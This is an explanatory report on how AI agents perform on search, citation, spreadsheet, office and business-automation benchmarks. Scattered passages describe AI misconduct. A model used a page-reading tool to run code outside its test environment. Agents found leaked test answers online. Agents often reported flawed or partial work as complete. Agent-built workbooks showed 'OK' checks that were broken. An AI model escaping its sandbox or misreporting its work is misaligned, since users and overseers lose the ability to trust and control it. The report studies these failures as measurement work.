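Web pages can reach an agent as text, which language models handle well, so even a small model can learn to search. Chen and colleagues trained DR-Tulu2-4B, which scored 44.6% on BrowseComp despite being about a hundredth the size of the largest open model they compared it with. Less than two years earlier, OpenAI's deep research agent had led the field with 51.5%.

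Agents built to operate screens can also do research through text. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates phones and computers by looking at the screen. In one demonstration, it looks up what it needs by searching keywords and fetching pages before it starts operating the interface. The agent scored 64.1% on BrowseComp.

Short answers also make good training material, because a grader can set the reward by comparing the agent's answer with the right one. Chen and colleagues automated the question writing too. A research agent started from as few as 100 names or user queries, explored a collection of documents, and wrote questions along with the means of checking the answers. DR-Tulu2-4B was trained through reinforcement learning alone, without imitating a stronger model, and averaged 49.3% across ten benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for the best earlier open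 research agent.

This works less well for open questions. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier methods mostly produced short-answer questions about named things, and that these do not easily extend to other kinds of research. An essay has no single reference answer to compare it with. According to Anthropic, changing the AI judge on DRACO can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, although the ranking of the systems stays the same.

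Reading a page normally leaves it unchanged, so a mistake wastes only time and money. For the same reason, developers can train an agent on a stored copy of the web. Chen and colleagues predicted which queries an agent was likely to send, downloaded the resulting pages once and used them for training. This cut the time spent waiting for searches from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds per attempt, and the search bill from $4,548 to $17.52. Agents trained on the copy did as well on the live web as agents trained on the live web itself. A stored copy of a booking site would be much less useful, because the site has to respond to each booking and return to its starting state before the next attempt.

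Anthropic found that if a page-reading tool accepted any address a model made up, the model could use web services to run its own code outside the test environment. In its September tests on Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic therefore allowed the tool to open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation.

Search is also easy to divide among several agents, because the agents do not interfere with each other. In Anthropic's July tests, a team of ten copies of Opus 5 scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, 3.1 points more than the best single agent. The team was 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a budget of 10 million tokens. A team of five was 5.6 times as fast, so doubling the team saved little time. The cost rose with the number of agents.

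Programming gained less than search from using several agents. When Anthropic had five agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, they were only 2.2 times as fast as one agent at reaching the same score. The comparison with search is rough, partly because each agent in the search team was limited to 1 million tokens, while the single search agent could use 10 million.

A search can also succeed after many failures, because one good source may settle the question. Suppose each query has a 10% chance of finding the decisive page. If the queries were independent, the chance that at least one of 27 succeeds would be

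1 − 0.9²⁷ ≈ 94%

A desktop job with 27 checks, by contrast, fails if any one of them fails. Real search queries are not independent, because an agent that has misunderstood the question may repeat the same mistake. The agent must also recognise the right page when it finds it. But persistence seems to help. OpenRouter's best result came with the largest search budget, and Chen and colleagues found that training with a weaker search engine produced a more persistent agent, which did better on the live web.

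### Citations in long reports

Every claim in a long report needs support, so one good source is not enough. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 130 research queries. A program split each report into claims, matched them with their citations, and opened each cited page to check whether the link worked. An AI judge then decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim.

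For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of cited links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant. But the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that a claim is correct.

Support also fell as the agents searched more. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models:

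| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts when combining many sources. But their method may overstate the problem. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the citation was not meant to support. The judge also counted claims as unsupported when it was unsure about them. The tested models date from before the summer of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

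Other tests give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research to 94% for Claude with search. It also cites DRACO, on which the best system in the original tests scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. These percentages come from different questions and grading rules, so they do not show a trend, but all of these systems left a substantial number of errors for the reader to find.

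Some errors arise only when an agent puts the report together. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces mistakes through systems in which a coordinating agent, the orchestrator, assembles the work of other agents. In two systems with stronger models, the other agents mainly invented information, while the orchestrator mainly made citation errors. A system with smaller models invented information at every stage. Checking only the research notes would miss many of the errors in the stronger systems' final reports.

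These tests also concentrate on the open web. Onweller and colleagues left out systems that search a company's internal documents, and some links in their test failed because of paywalls or software that blocks bots. A high BrowseComp score doesn't show that an agent can find a contract in a company's files or an article in a subscription journal.

### Leaked answers

An agent with web access may also find the test questions online, because people repost them on data-sharing sites, exam forums and flashcard pages, sometimes with the answers. Wang and colleagues looked for such leaks in six sets of medical questions, mainly using Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research agent. They distinguished between pages that only appeared to belong to a benchmark, pages that contained the question or its source, and pages that also gave the answer.

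On MedMCQA, an older and widely copied question set, the agent came across the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. It answered 97.5% of questions correctly when it had found the answer but not the question's wording on a separate page. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA, another older set.

Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflate scores by up to four percentage points, with the largest effect on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 and 20.8% on those where its searches returned no suspicious web addresses. But it found the actual answer to only three of the 149, which could add at most two points to its score. The other questions with suspicious addresses may have been easier.

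Web search also helps when leaked answers are rare. On MedXpertQA, a newer set of medical questions, web access raised the same agent's score from 28.5% to 40.6%, although the agent found leaked answers for only about 1% of the questions.

The known effect of leaked answers on BrowseComp scores is also small. Anthropic rechecked Claude Opus 4.6 with a better leak detector, found three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways and lowered its score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a team of agents, the detector flagged 11 more questions. When Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran those questions, the team still got eight right. Such corrections depend on the developer catching every leak, which is another reason to use a fixed collection of documents.

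### Acting on a website

Finding a hotel's cancellation policy and booking a room there are different tasks, even on the same website. To book, the agent must choose the right dates, fill in the form and submit it once. If it misreads a date, it may reserve the wrong night, and if it tries again after a slow response, it may book twice. It cannot undo either mistake by reading more pages.

WebArena tests this kind of work on copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. Its tasks include posting messages and changing records as well as looking things up. The best result Steel.dev listed in July 2026 was 74.3%, by the WebTactix framework with the DeepSeek V3.2 model. People completed about 78% of the tasks in tests by the benchmark's designers.

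That 74.3% is well below the scores of over 90% on BrowseComp, but it is probably a poor guide to the best models' abilities, since DeepSeek V3.2 scored only 40.1% on BrowseComp in Wizwand's 2025 listing. By December, Artificial Analysis judged that leading models were close to the highest possible scores on other public browser tests too, and they scored 98% on its own short office tasks in a browser. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reports only a gain in speed on Mind2Web, another test of web actions. Tasks took a little over half as long as with GPT-5.6 Sol, because of both the new model and a faster harness.

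On short web tasks, acting has largely caught up with searching. Longer jobs are still much harder, even when the agent does not have to use a screen. AutomationBench, from the automation company Zapier, places an agent in a simulated company with 47 applications, which it controls entirely through APIs. The agent has to find the right commands, follow company policies and make dozens of changes that depend on one another, and it passes only if the final records pass every check. In OpenAI's September table, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% and Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9%, although both scored above 90% on BrowseComp. Working in text is therefore only part of why search improved first. A search agent can also be wrong many times before it answers without failing the task.

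## Can models now handle spreadsheets and office documents?

The best models now do short office jobs almost without error. In December 2026, three of them scored 98% on editing tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint, working only from screenshots. Professional workbooks are much harder. In an October test, the best agent built an acceptable financial model in only 16% of the tasks. When the strongest agents got the numbers wrong, it was mostly because they misread the instructions or lacked professional judgement.

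### Why spreadsheets were hard

A spreadsheet puts hundreds of small, nearly identical targets on one screen, and in Excel for the web an agent sees them only as an image. A click that is off by one row selects another valid cell, whereas a click that misses a button on a web form often does nothing. Whatever the agent then types replaces the old value without a warning and can change the result of every formula that uses that cell.

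The picture also leaves out the parts of a large sheet that lie outside the window, and cells normally show the results of formulas instead of the formulas themselves. A total that someone typed in therefore looks the same as one that will update when the figures change.

*An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* (Sigurðarson, 2026) describes a forum question about a counter that displayed "000" while Excel warned of a circular reference. The warning appeared because the formula took the maximum of a range that included its own cell. The zeros came from the cell's number format and were unrelated to the fault. An agent that looked only at the grid could not have found the cause.

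### Forum questions, 2024 to 2026

*SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark built from 912 questions that people had posted on Excel forums and blogs. More than a third of the spreadsheets have several tables on one sheet, and over 40% have tables with nested, incomplete or missing headings. Most models answered by writing Python code, so the test measured how well they could understand a spreadsheet and edit it with code, not whether they could operate it by clicking.

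For most questions, annotators also made two more versions of the file by changing the data to include awkward cases, such as an empty cell where a zero belonged. Code that works only on the original file fails on these versions.

GPT-4o scored 18% with partial credit for getting some of the files right and 15% when it had to get all of them right. Microsoft's Copilot in Excel scored about 20%, but was tested on only a twentieth of the questions. Four Excel experts, who answered 50 of the questions, scored 71% with partial credit and 62% without.

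GPT-4o scored 10.5% on sheets with more than ten columns and 22.5% on narrower ones. In one task, it read a lookup table only up to the tenth row, so it failed to highlight three cells.

Scores rose quickly after that. Shortcut, which makes a spreadsheet agent, published an undated ranking with its own product first at 59.25% and Copilot's newer agent mode second at 57.2%. By June 2026, the agent in WPS, a Chinese office suite, had the top score on all 912 questions at 73.46%, according to 新浪科技's *WPS AI表格Agent登顶SpreadsheetBench榜单，超越Microsoft、OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is about level with the experts, although they answered only a small sample of the questions.

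Some of the remaining failures are due to flawed questions. In late 2025, the benchmark's makers released a subset of 400 questions that experts had reviewed, leaving out those that were too ambiguous or too simple. GRID, a company that sells a spreadsheet engine, scored 91.25% on this subset in July 2026 using Claude Sonnet 5. The 18-point difference from the WPS score is little evidence of progress between June and July, because the questions were different. GRID's agents solved all but three of the 400 questions in at least one run, and Sigurðarson considers those three arguably defective.

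GRID also measured how much scores vary by chance. It ran the same agent five times on 100 questions, with the model set to choose the most likely token at every step. The agent got 12 of the questions right in some runs and wrong in others, so a lead of one or two points on this test means little.

### Fifty-two office tasks in a browser

In SpreadsheetBench, a model can work on the file directly. Artificial Analysis instead tested whether models could edit Office files using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. It put the files in a real folder on OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage, and gave each model a short brief for editing them in Excel, Word or PowerPoint for the web. The model got no extracted document text, no accessibility tree and no direct access to the files.

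A model could send several actions in one call. Most tasks allowed 120 turns, plus 50 more if the model had to deliver a second file, and each task had a two-hour limit. A script then checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Each score is an average of partial credit over the 52 tasks, so it doesn't show how many files were perfect. But most of the points the leaders lost came from two tasks, Memorial Cards and Music Charts, which require the model to follow a drawn line.

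| Model | All 52 tasks | Without the two line-following tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 99.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97% | 99.5% |

Opus 5.5 averaged 98% overall and got full marks on the other 50 tasks, so it earned only about half the marks on these two. It is still weak at following a line by eye, though this probably matters in few office jobs.

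Artificial Analysis had planned to use the tasks as a benchmark. It made tasks harder until a model failed and expanded the parts that had caused failures, among other changes. None of this produced fair tasks that separated the best models by how well they used the browser, so it published its findings instead and called this kind of work "solved".

The models differ more in speed. Artificial Analysis estimated the time per task by dividing the length of a model's output by its output speed. The estimates are 1.5 minutes for Astra and Sol, 1.9 minutes for Terra, 7.8 minutes for Opus 5.5 and an hour for MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

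### Misread values and false reports of success

Artificial Analysis audited seven models to find out why they lost points. Misreading the screen caused 48% to 100% of the losses, depending on the model. Five of the models (Terra, Opus 5.5, Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon) lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. In the first OSWorld tests, by contrast, models mostly failed because they couldn't locate things on the screen.

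A misread value can be harder to catch than a bad click. The next screenshot may show that an agent typed into the wrong cell, but if the agent misreads a number and enters it in the right cell, the screenshot will look as the agent intended. To find the error, the agent has to reread the number correctly in the source.

The agents' reports rarely revealed the problem. Each agent had instructions to finish once it believed the work was complete. In 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent still reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

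The 400 attempts include only those with errors, so the 87% figure means that when a file contains an error, the report rarely mentions it. It doesn't mean that 87% of all reports of success are false. Many of these reports are probably honest mistakes, since an agent that has misread a number has no sign that anything is wrong. Either way, the user has to check the file against its sources.

Artificial Analysis concludes that retries don't help much. For Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Haiku 5.5 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong in every attempt.

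GRID's results look similar. In a typical run, its agent with Sonnet 5 failed 35 to 45 of the 400 questions. It failed 14 questions in all seven runs, about a third of a typical run's failures. Sigurðarson attributes most failures to chance, which is consistent with the other two thirds not recurring in every run. Another attempt would often correct an error, but a user without the answers can't easily tell which attempt is right, and comparing attempts won't expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

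### The same tasks with code

Artificial Analysis also gave the models the same briefs and files but no browser. The models could only run code, view images and mark the task as finished. The top models scored two to three points higher this way, and each attempt cost much less.

| Model | Cost per attempt in the browser | Cost per attempt with code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $0.17 | $0.087 |
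| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2.90 | $0.94 |

Astra and Sol also cost about half as much with code. Opus 5.5 had lost points only on the two line-following tasks, so its improvement must have come from those, presumably because code can read details from the file that are hard to see in a screenshot. The test may understate the advantage of code, because some briefs mention actions in the Office interface, such as cutting with Ctrl+X, and Artificial Analysis didn't rewrite them.

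But code can also introduce errors without flagging them. Because openpyxl can't calculate formulas, many agents use LibreOffice for that step. In November 2026, GRID reported that LibreOffice matched Excel's results in 87.4% of more than 100,000 test cases. The cases were deliberately difficult, so the error rate in ordinary workbooks should be much lower.

The larger risk comes from letting LibreOffice save the file. Financial models often contain a sensitivity table, which shows how a result such as a share price changes under different assumptions. According to GRID, LibreOffice can save this table as a formula that Excel doesn't have. Excel then offers to repair the file and replaces the whole table with fixed numbers, which are correct at first but no longer change when someone edits an assumption. GRID sells a competing product, so it has an interest in pointing out such faults.

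### Longer jobs in existing workbooks

The 98% scores cover only the 52 short tasks. Artificial Analysis also built 25 longer banking tasks from a scenario in AA-Briefcase, its knowledge-work benchmark, which it grades on task success, analysis and presentation. The banking tasks have a median of ten source files and allow 350 to 900 turns, compared with 108 to 170 for the short tasks. Using the screen costs more on longer jobs. On the banking tasks, using code was about 80% cheaper than using the browser for Terra and about 90% cheaper for Luna.

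*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tests agents on business workbooks that average 11.8 sheets. Finance experts created the tasks by taking complete workbooks based on company filings and other business data, then removing parts, planting errors or asking for charts. The average task requires changing 593.5 cells. In the debugging tasks, the instructions don't specify the type or location of the errors.

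Except in the chart tasks, an agent passes only if every cell in the finished file matches the experts' version, including the cells it should have left alone. In the first results on the SpreadsheetBench leaderboard, from March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 34.89%. Agents worked on the files through commands and code and did not have to click on cells.

| Task type | Required cells correct, Opus 4.6 | Whole files correct, Opus 4.6 |
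|---|---|---|
| Filling in templates | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Financial models | 89.7% | 34.0% |
| Debugging | 50.4% | 12.0% |

The financial models require changes to more than 1,100 cells on average. If errors were spread randomly across cells, an agent that got 90% of cells right would almost never produce a perfect file. Opus 4.6 produced perfect files for a third of the financial models, which suggests that its errors were concentrated in certain files. A wrong formula near the start of a calculation can make every cell that depends on it wrong.

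In one task, Opus 4.6 had to fill the gaps in a bank's financial model. It used textbook formulas, such as total equity divided by the number of shares, but pointed them to the wrong rows. Only 4.1% of the required cells were correct. An automated analysis of Opus 4.6's failures found that it most often inspected the workbook too little or chose the wrong cells to change.

These scores are already old. By September, the WPS agent led with 50.86%, according to another Chinese report, *从表格到教育医疗，国产垂类AI正跑赢国际大厂？* (张, 2026). The rivals named there were still Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so newer models would probably do better.

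### Financial models from scratch

In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, much of the workbook's structure already exists. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only instructions, input data and questions, so they had to design the financial model themselves. Its benchmark, MBABench-2.0, has 101 tasks. The paper estimates that the longest task would take 33 hours for a modeller with at least three years' experience.

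One task is to forecast a company's financial statements for each of 3,653 days, estimate the company's value and answer 130 questions. Some costs average $100 a day over a full week but occur only on weekdays, so the agent must enter $140 for each weekday. If it enters $100, the weekly cost is $500 instead of $700, and the error carries into every later day's cash balance.

Other people have to check and reuse a financial model, so Poeltl and colleagues wrote 129 criteria that cover its structure and presentation as well as the correctness of its answers. For example, one clearly labelled date should control the whole timeline, so that a user can move a delayed transaction by changing a single cell. Agents received a guide to the house style but not the criteria. To pass, a workbook must answer every question correctly and break no more than a few of the other criteria.

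Fixed rules check 20 of the criteria, and an AI judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol decides the other 109. Experts graded 12 of the workbooks independently, and the judge matched 96.4% of their decisions. It missed 11.1% of the faults they found and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the points they accepted. Poeltl and colleagues therefore regard the pass rates as upper limits.

The study tested more than 20 combinations of model and harness. GPT-6 Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, did best, passing 16% of the tasks. There is no human baseline, so it isn't clear how many workbooks made by professionals would pass. Some criteria are minor, such as aligning numbers to the right, but a workbook can pass with a few violations.

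The agents did better on the numbers alone. The best agents answered every question correctly on most easy tasks, but the top result was 59% on tasks of medium difficulty or above and 45% on the hardest group. Changing the commercial harness affected the pass rate a lot but numerical accuracy only a little.

Poeltl and colleagues sorted the attempts with wrong answers by cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
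|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paying a full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Comparing a profit that includes other income with a budget that excludes it |
| Delivery and technical failures | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Errors in building the model | 11% | Recording a tax payment as money coming in |
| No check for implausible results | 2% | Letting the share of customers using a product exceed 100% |

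Misread instructions and poor judgement caused 85% of the Claude and GPT agents' failures. These agents made such mistakes about as often as the weaker agents did, but their better technical skill let them avoid most of the problems the others had with building and delivering the workbook.

The daily forecasting task shows why numerical accuracy alone can be misleading. Only Claude Fable 5.1, working in Anthropic's Cowork product, answered all 130 questions correctly. Its workbook still failed because the dates and the ten-year period were fixed, and it broke when a user substantially changed important inputs.

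Workbooks for financial models often have a cell that displays "OK" if all their internal checks pass. In dozens of workbooks by several agents, this cell displayed "OK" even though some checks were broken. In one by Grok 4.6, the formula counted the cells that showed "FAIL" but ignored cells with error values such as `#VALUE!`, so a broken check counted as a pass.

### Finding figures and working with them

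In 2025, models could often find a figure on the web but had trouble entering it in a program through the screen. They no longer have this trouble with short spreadsheet tasks. But models still struggle to work out how the figures in a large workbook depend on one another and to decide how to build a new workbook, even when they use code instead of clicking.

Claude Opus 5.5's scores vary widely by task. It scored 98% on Artificial Analysis' short office tasks. In November 2026, it scored 67.85% on financial research tasks in Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*, less than two points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. On GDP.xlsx, where a model must answer by following evidence across a professional workbook, it scored 30.3% on an undated leaderboard in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*. Gemini 4 Argon led that test with 38.3%. The three tests use different tasks and grading rules, so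 their scores are only roughly comparable.

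## When should an agent call code or an API instead of clicking?

An agent should use code or an API when a program has commands for the whole job and the agent can read the results back. This usually takes fewer steps than working through the screen. The agent needs the screen when no suitable command exists, the user doesn't have access to one, or the work depends on how something looks. Many jobs need both commands and the screen. Even with an API, the agent still has to work out which record to change and which rule applies, so agents that work entirely through APIs still fail many business tasks.

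### How a tool call works

A model can call only the functions that its harness describes to it. A description gives the function's name, its purpose and the inputs it accepts. This invented one lets an agent change the stage of a sales deal:

```json
{
  "name": "update_deal",
  "description": "Change the stage of one sales deal.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "deal_id": {"type": "string"},
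      "stage": {"enum": ["Open", "Won", "Lost"]}
    },
    "required": ["deal_id", "stage"]
  }
}
```

To use the function, the model sends a tool call such as `update_deal(deal_id="D-17", stage="Won")`. The harness passes it to the sales program and returns the result, perhaps the updated record or an error if the deal doesn't exist. After an error, the model can correct the request and try again. But if D-17 is another customer's deal, the request is still valid, so no error appears.

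Each program needs software to connect it to each harness, so 10 harnesses and 100 programs could require 1,000 separate connectors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common format that avoids this. A program's maker, or anyone else with access to its API, writes one MCP server, which lists the available functions and carries out the calls. Any harness that follows the protocol can fetch the list, show it to the model and pass on the model's requests. The 10 harnesses and 100 programs then need about 110 pieces of software.

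MCP standardises how an agent connects to a program, but it doesn't add functions to the program. If nobody has written a function for merging two customer records, an agent can't merge them through MCP.

### One sales task by two routes

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* includes a worked example of a business task. A user reports that a deal with Meridian Corp has closed, and asks the agent to mark it as won and notify the right team. The agent has to find the details itself:

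- The customer database also contains similar deals with Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation.
- The spreadsheets contain old and new values for the exchange rate and the customer's tier, and only the newest are correct.
- An email explains which team to notify for each tier. It adds a second team if the account has a serious support case open, and the parent company has one.

The deal is worth €120,000, or $156,000 at the latest rate of 1.30. The customer is in the Enterprise tier, so the notice must go to the executive team and the support escalation team.

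| Stage | Through APIs | Through the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Find the deal | Search for "Meridian" and receive three records with their IDs | Type the name into a search box and read three similar rows |
| Find the rate and tier | Request the values in both sheets | Open each sheet and scroll to the newest row |
| Find the rule | Search the messages for the routing policy | Search the inbox, open the email and read it |
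| Mark the deal as won | Send one request with the deal's ID | Open the deal, choose a stage and save |
| Send the notices | Send two requests | Fill in and send two emails |
| Check the work | Request the deal and the sent messages again | Reload the deal and open the sent folder |

Zapier tests only the API route, but Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs* compares both routes on one job in a company's admin panel. The screen route took 53 steps and 551,000 tokens, while the API route took 8 calls and 12,000 tokens. The screen route therefore needed about seven times as many steps, and each step used about seven times as many tokens (roughly 10,400 against 1,500). Reflex sells software that generates such APIs, so it has an interest in the result, and one job can't establish a general ratio. Code was also cheaper than the browser on the office tasks in Artificial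 Analysis' test, but by a smaller factor.

The API also makes the result easier to check. The agent can request the deal by its ID and confirm that the stage field is set to "Won". On the screen, the agent has to find the deal again and read the page correctly, and the page may show a change that the program hasn't saved.

Neither route prevents mistakes in the agent's reasoning. If the agent uses the old exchange rate of 1.10, it will report $132,000, and the email program will accept the message. Zapier's grader therefore makes six checks on the final data. Three require the correct deal to be won and the two teams to have the right details. The other three require that three other teams received no notice, so an agent can't pass by emailing everyone.

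### What AutomationBench measures

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), which Zapier published in April, consists of tasks like this one in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and HR. The agent gets only two tools. One searches the descriptions of about 500 API commands by keyword and returns the five best matches. The other sends a request to a simulated program. The agent has up to 50 steps and gets no credit for unfinished work.

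In the first results, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 9.9%. By September, OpenAI had reported 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 31.4%, but Zapier notes that Opus 5 substituted for it on about 40% of the tasks because Fable 5.1's safety filter had blocked some steps.

In version 1.0.6 of Zapier's leaderboard, from December, the best score in each business area ranges from 43% in HR (GPT-6.2 Astra) to 68% in marketing and operations (Gemini 4 Neon). These six scores average about 58%, so no single model can have an overall score much above that.

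Models have more trouble working out which requests to make than sending them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, passed 1.5% of the tasks under the normal rules, and 3.8% when Shepard and Salimans gave it only the tools each task needed. With hints about which commands to use and where to find the right inputs, small models such as Haiku scored around 80% to 100%. Haiku also passed 97% of a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions.

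Without the hints, agents often gave up after a few searches or looked in the customer database for something that was in a spreadsheet. Some handled part of a list and reported that they had finished it. Others paraphrased text they should have copied exactly. In April, when the leading models failed, they reported success 72% to 91% of the time, much as agents did in Artificial Analysis' office tasks.

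Artificial Analysis runs the same private tasks but gives credit for unfinished work. It divides nearly 12,000 checks into objectives, which the agent must achieve, and guardrails, which hold at the start and which the agent must not break. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) scored Claude Fable 5 at 48.6% in July. OpenAI's table lists the same model at 17.4% under the strict rule.

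By late November, Gemini 4 Neon led Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* with a score of 79.3%. It completed 94% of the objectives, so it lost most of its points for breaking guardrails. The small and much older Gemma 3 was among the models with the fewest violations, averaging 0.00 per task. An agent that changes nothing breaks no guardrails, so a low violation count means little without the number of objectives completed.

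### Success on every attempt

A company that runs the same job every day needs the agent to succeed each time. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that k attempts all succeed is pᵏ. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of succeeding five days in a row.

For a benchmark with N tasks, the expected share that passes on every one of k attempts is

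pass^k = (p(1)ᵏ + p(2)ᵏ + … + p(N)ᵏ) / N

where p(i) is the chance of success on task i. Raising a probability below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, so this share is lower than the average success rate. The two are equal only if every task either always passes or always fails.

In September, Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a framework for building websites, reported results from a coding test in which tasks were attempted more than once. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 58 of 63 runs (92%) and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. If each task had three runs, the unsolved task would account for three of the five failures. The other two would fall on one or two tasks, so the model would have passed 18 or 19 tasks every time (86% or 90%).

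If every task had had the same 92% chance of success, only about 78% of them would have passed all three times. The real figure is higher because most of the failures were on one task. A user could learn not to give the agent that kind of task, whereas failures scattered at random would be harder to avoid.

Some benchmarks instead count a task as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeds, which raises an agent's score. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether agents can work out how compiled software functions, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

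A steady average score doesn't show that an agent is consistent. AutomationBench scores typically vary by no more than one percentage point between runs, but an agent that scores 40% every time could be passing different tasks in each run. Models with similar averages do pass different tasks. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within half a point of each other in April, yet Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus solved.

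### OSWorld without the screen

Many OSWorld tasks require little use of the screen. Epoch AI found that an agent could complete about 15% of the benchmark's tasks using only a terminal, where people type commands to the operating system. One such task is to force a frozen copy of LibreOffice Writer to quit. In another 30% or so, the agent could replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. For example, it might look at the screen to see which spreadsheet is open, then fill the blank cells with a script.

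The grader accepts a result whether the agent used code or clicked. Epoch also saw models install Python packages even though they had no separate code tool. Claude Sonnet 4 did this to collect contact details from several documents into a spreadsheet. An agent listed as having no coding tool may therefore still have used code.

In *WeaveBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used OSWorld to test an agent that could type commands but could not see the screen. It was about as accurate as an agent using the same model with screenshots, and it needed half as many steps. A high OSWorld score can therefore reflect skill with commands as much as skill with windows and menus.

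Li and colleagues then built a benchmark of 114 tasks meant to require both routes. In one, the agent watches a dashboard for a spike in server errors, edits the server's configuration file and checks the dashboard again to see if the errors have stopped. In another, it plays a game to find a fault and repairs the code.

| Benchmark | Screen only | Commands or tools only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
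| MCPWorld | 70.7% | 53.2% | 75.1% |
| OSWorld-MCP | 40.1% | not given | 43.3% |
| WeaveBench, Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 35.1% |

WeaveBench was designed around tasks that neither clicking nor code could complete alone. The large gain from combining them shows that the design largely succeeded, but it doesn't show that most office work needs both. The screen-only score is also low because screenshots filled the model's memory before it could finish.

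### How agents combine the two routes

Some products set an order of preference. According to AIMultiple, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork first uses an MCP connector if there is one, then the browser for web pages that have no API. It controls the rest of the screen only when nothing else works, and asks permission before using each program.

In other harnesses, the model makes the choice at each step. *ToolCUA* (2026) describes a prompt that offers mouse and keyboard actions alongside MCP functions. Some MCP calls change nothing on the screen, so the prompt instructs the model to rely on the returned data instead of the next screenshot. It also instructs the model to read PDFs through the screen and to stop repeating a call that keeps failing.

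Models don't always use the tools they have. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) reports on an agent that called a tool on fewer than one task in five. It never called one for the media player VLC, although tools could have helped with 16 of the 17 VLC tasks. Reinforcement learning changed how the agent decided whether to call a tool, but it didn't teach the agent to use the tools well.

*OSWorld 2.0* compares how several models divided their work on its long tasks. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, API or file operations, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and about 37% on the screen. *OSWorld 2.0* also classifies each run by its main strategy. GPT-5.5 labelled the runs, including its own, and people then checked the labels. The last column shows the share of scored runs that earned no points.

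| Model | Mainly code, API or files | Mainly screen | Deliberate mix | Mainly searching and retrying | Zero score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 5% | 20% | 3% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14% | 27% | 47% | 12% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 14% | 62% | 7% | 22% |
| MiniMax M3 | 13% | 11% | 33% | 43% | 45% |

The paper says that switching back and forth between code and the screen is itself a way to fail, because MiniMax M3 changed approach most often and had the most zero scores. But the category it uses to count these switches also includes repeated attempts and unsuccessful searches. Planned use of both doesn't seem harmful, since Sonnet 4.6 mixed them in most of its runs and scored zero about half as often as MiniMax M3.

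The paper calls these patterns descriptive, not causal. Each model had only one run per task, and a weaker model may change its approach because it is already failing. The figures for Opus 4.7 also conflict, since the text says that 31% of its runs scored zero but the table of outcomes implies 17%.

The two approaches led to different mistakes in a purchase-order task. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows. Opus 4.7 used the spreadsheet on screen and kept the row intact, but missed a manager's approval in the team chat.

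The split between code and screen work depends on how researchers count. In WeaveBench, GPT-5.5 had a screenshot tool but more often took screenshots by typing a command, and it also used scripts to move the mouse. Screen actions made up 33.9% of its tool calls at first count, but 62.9% once Li and colleagues included those made through commands.

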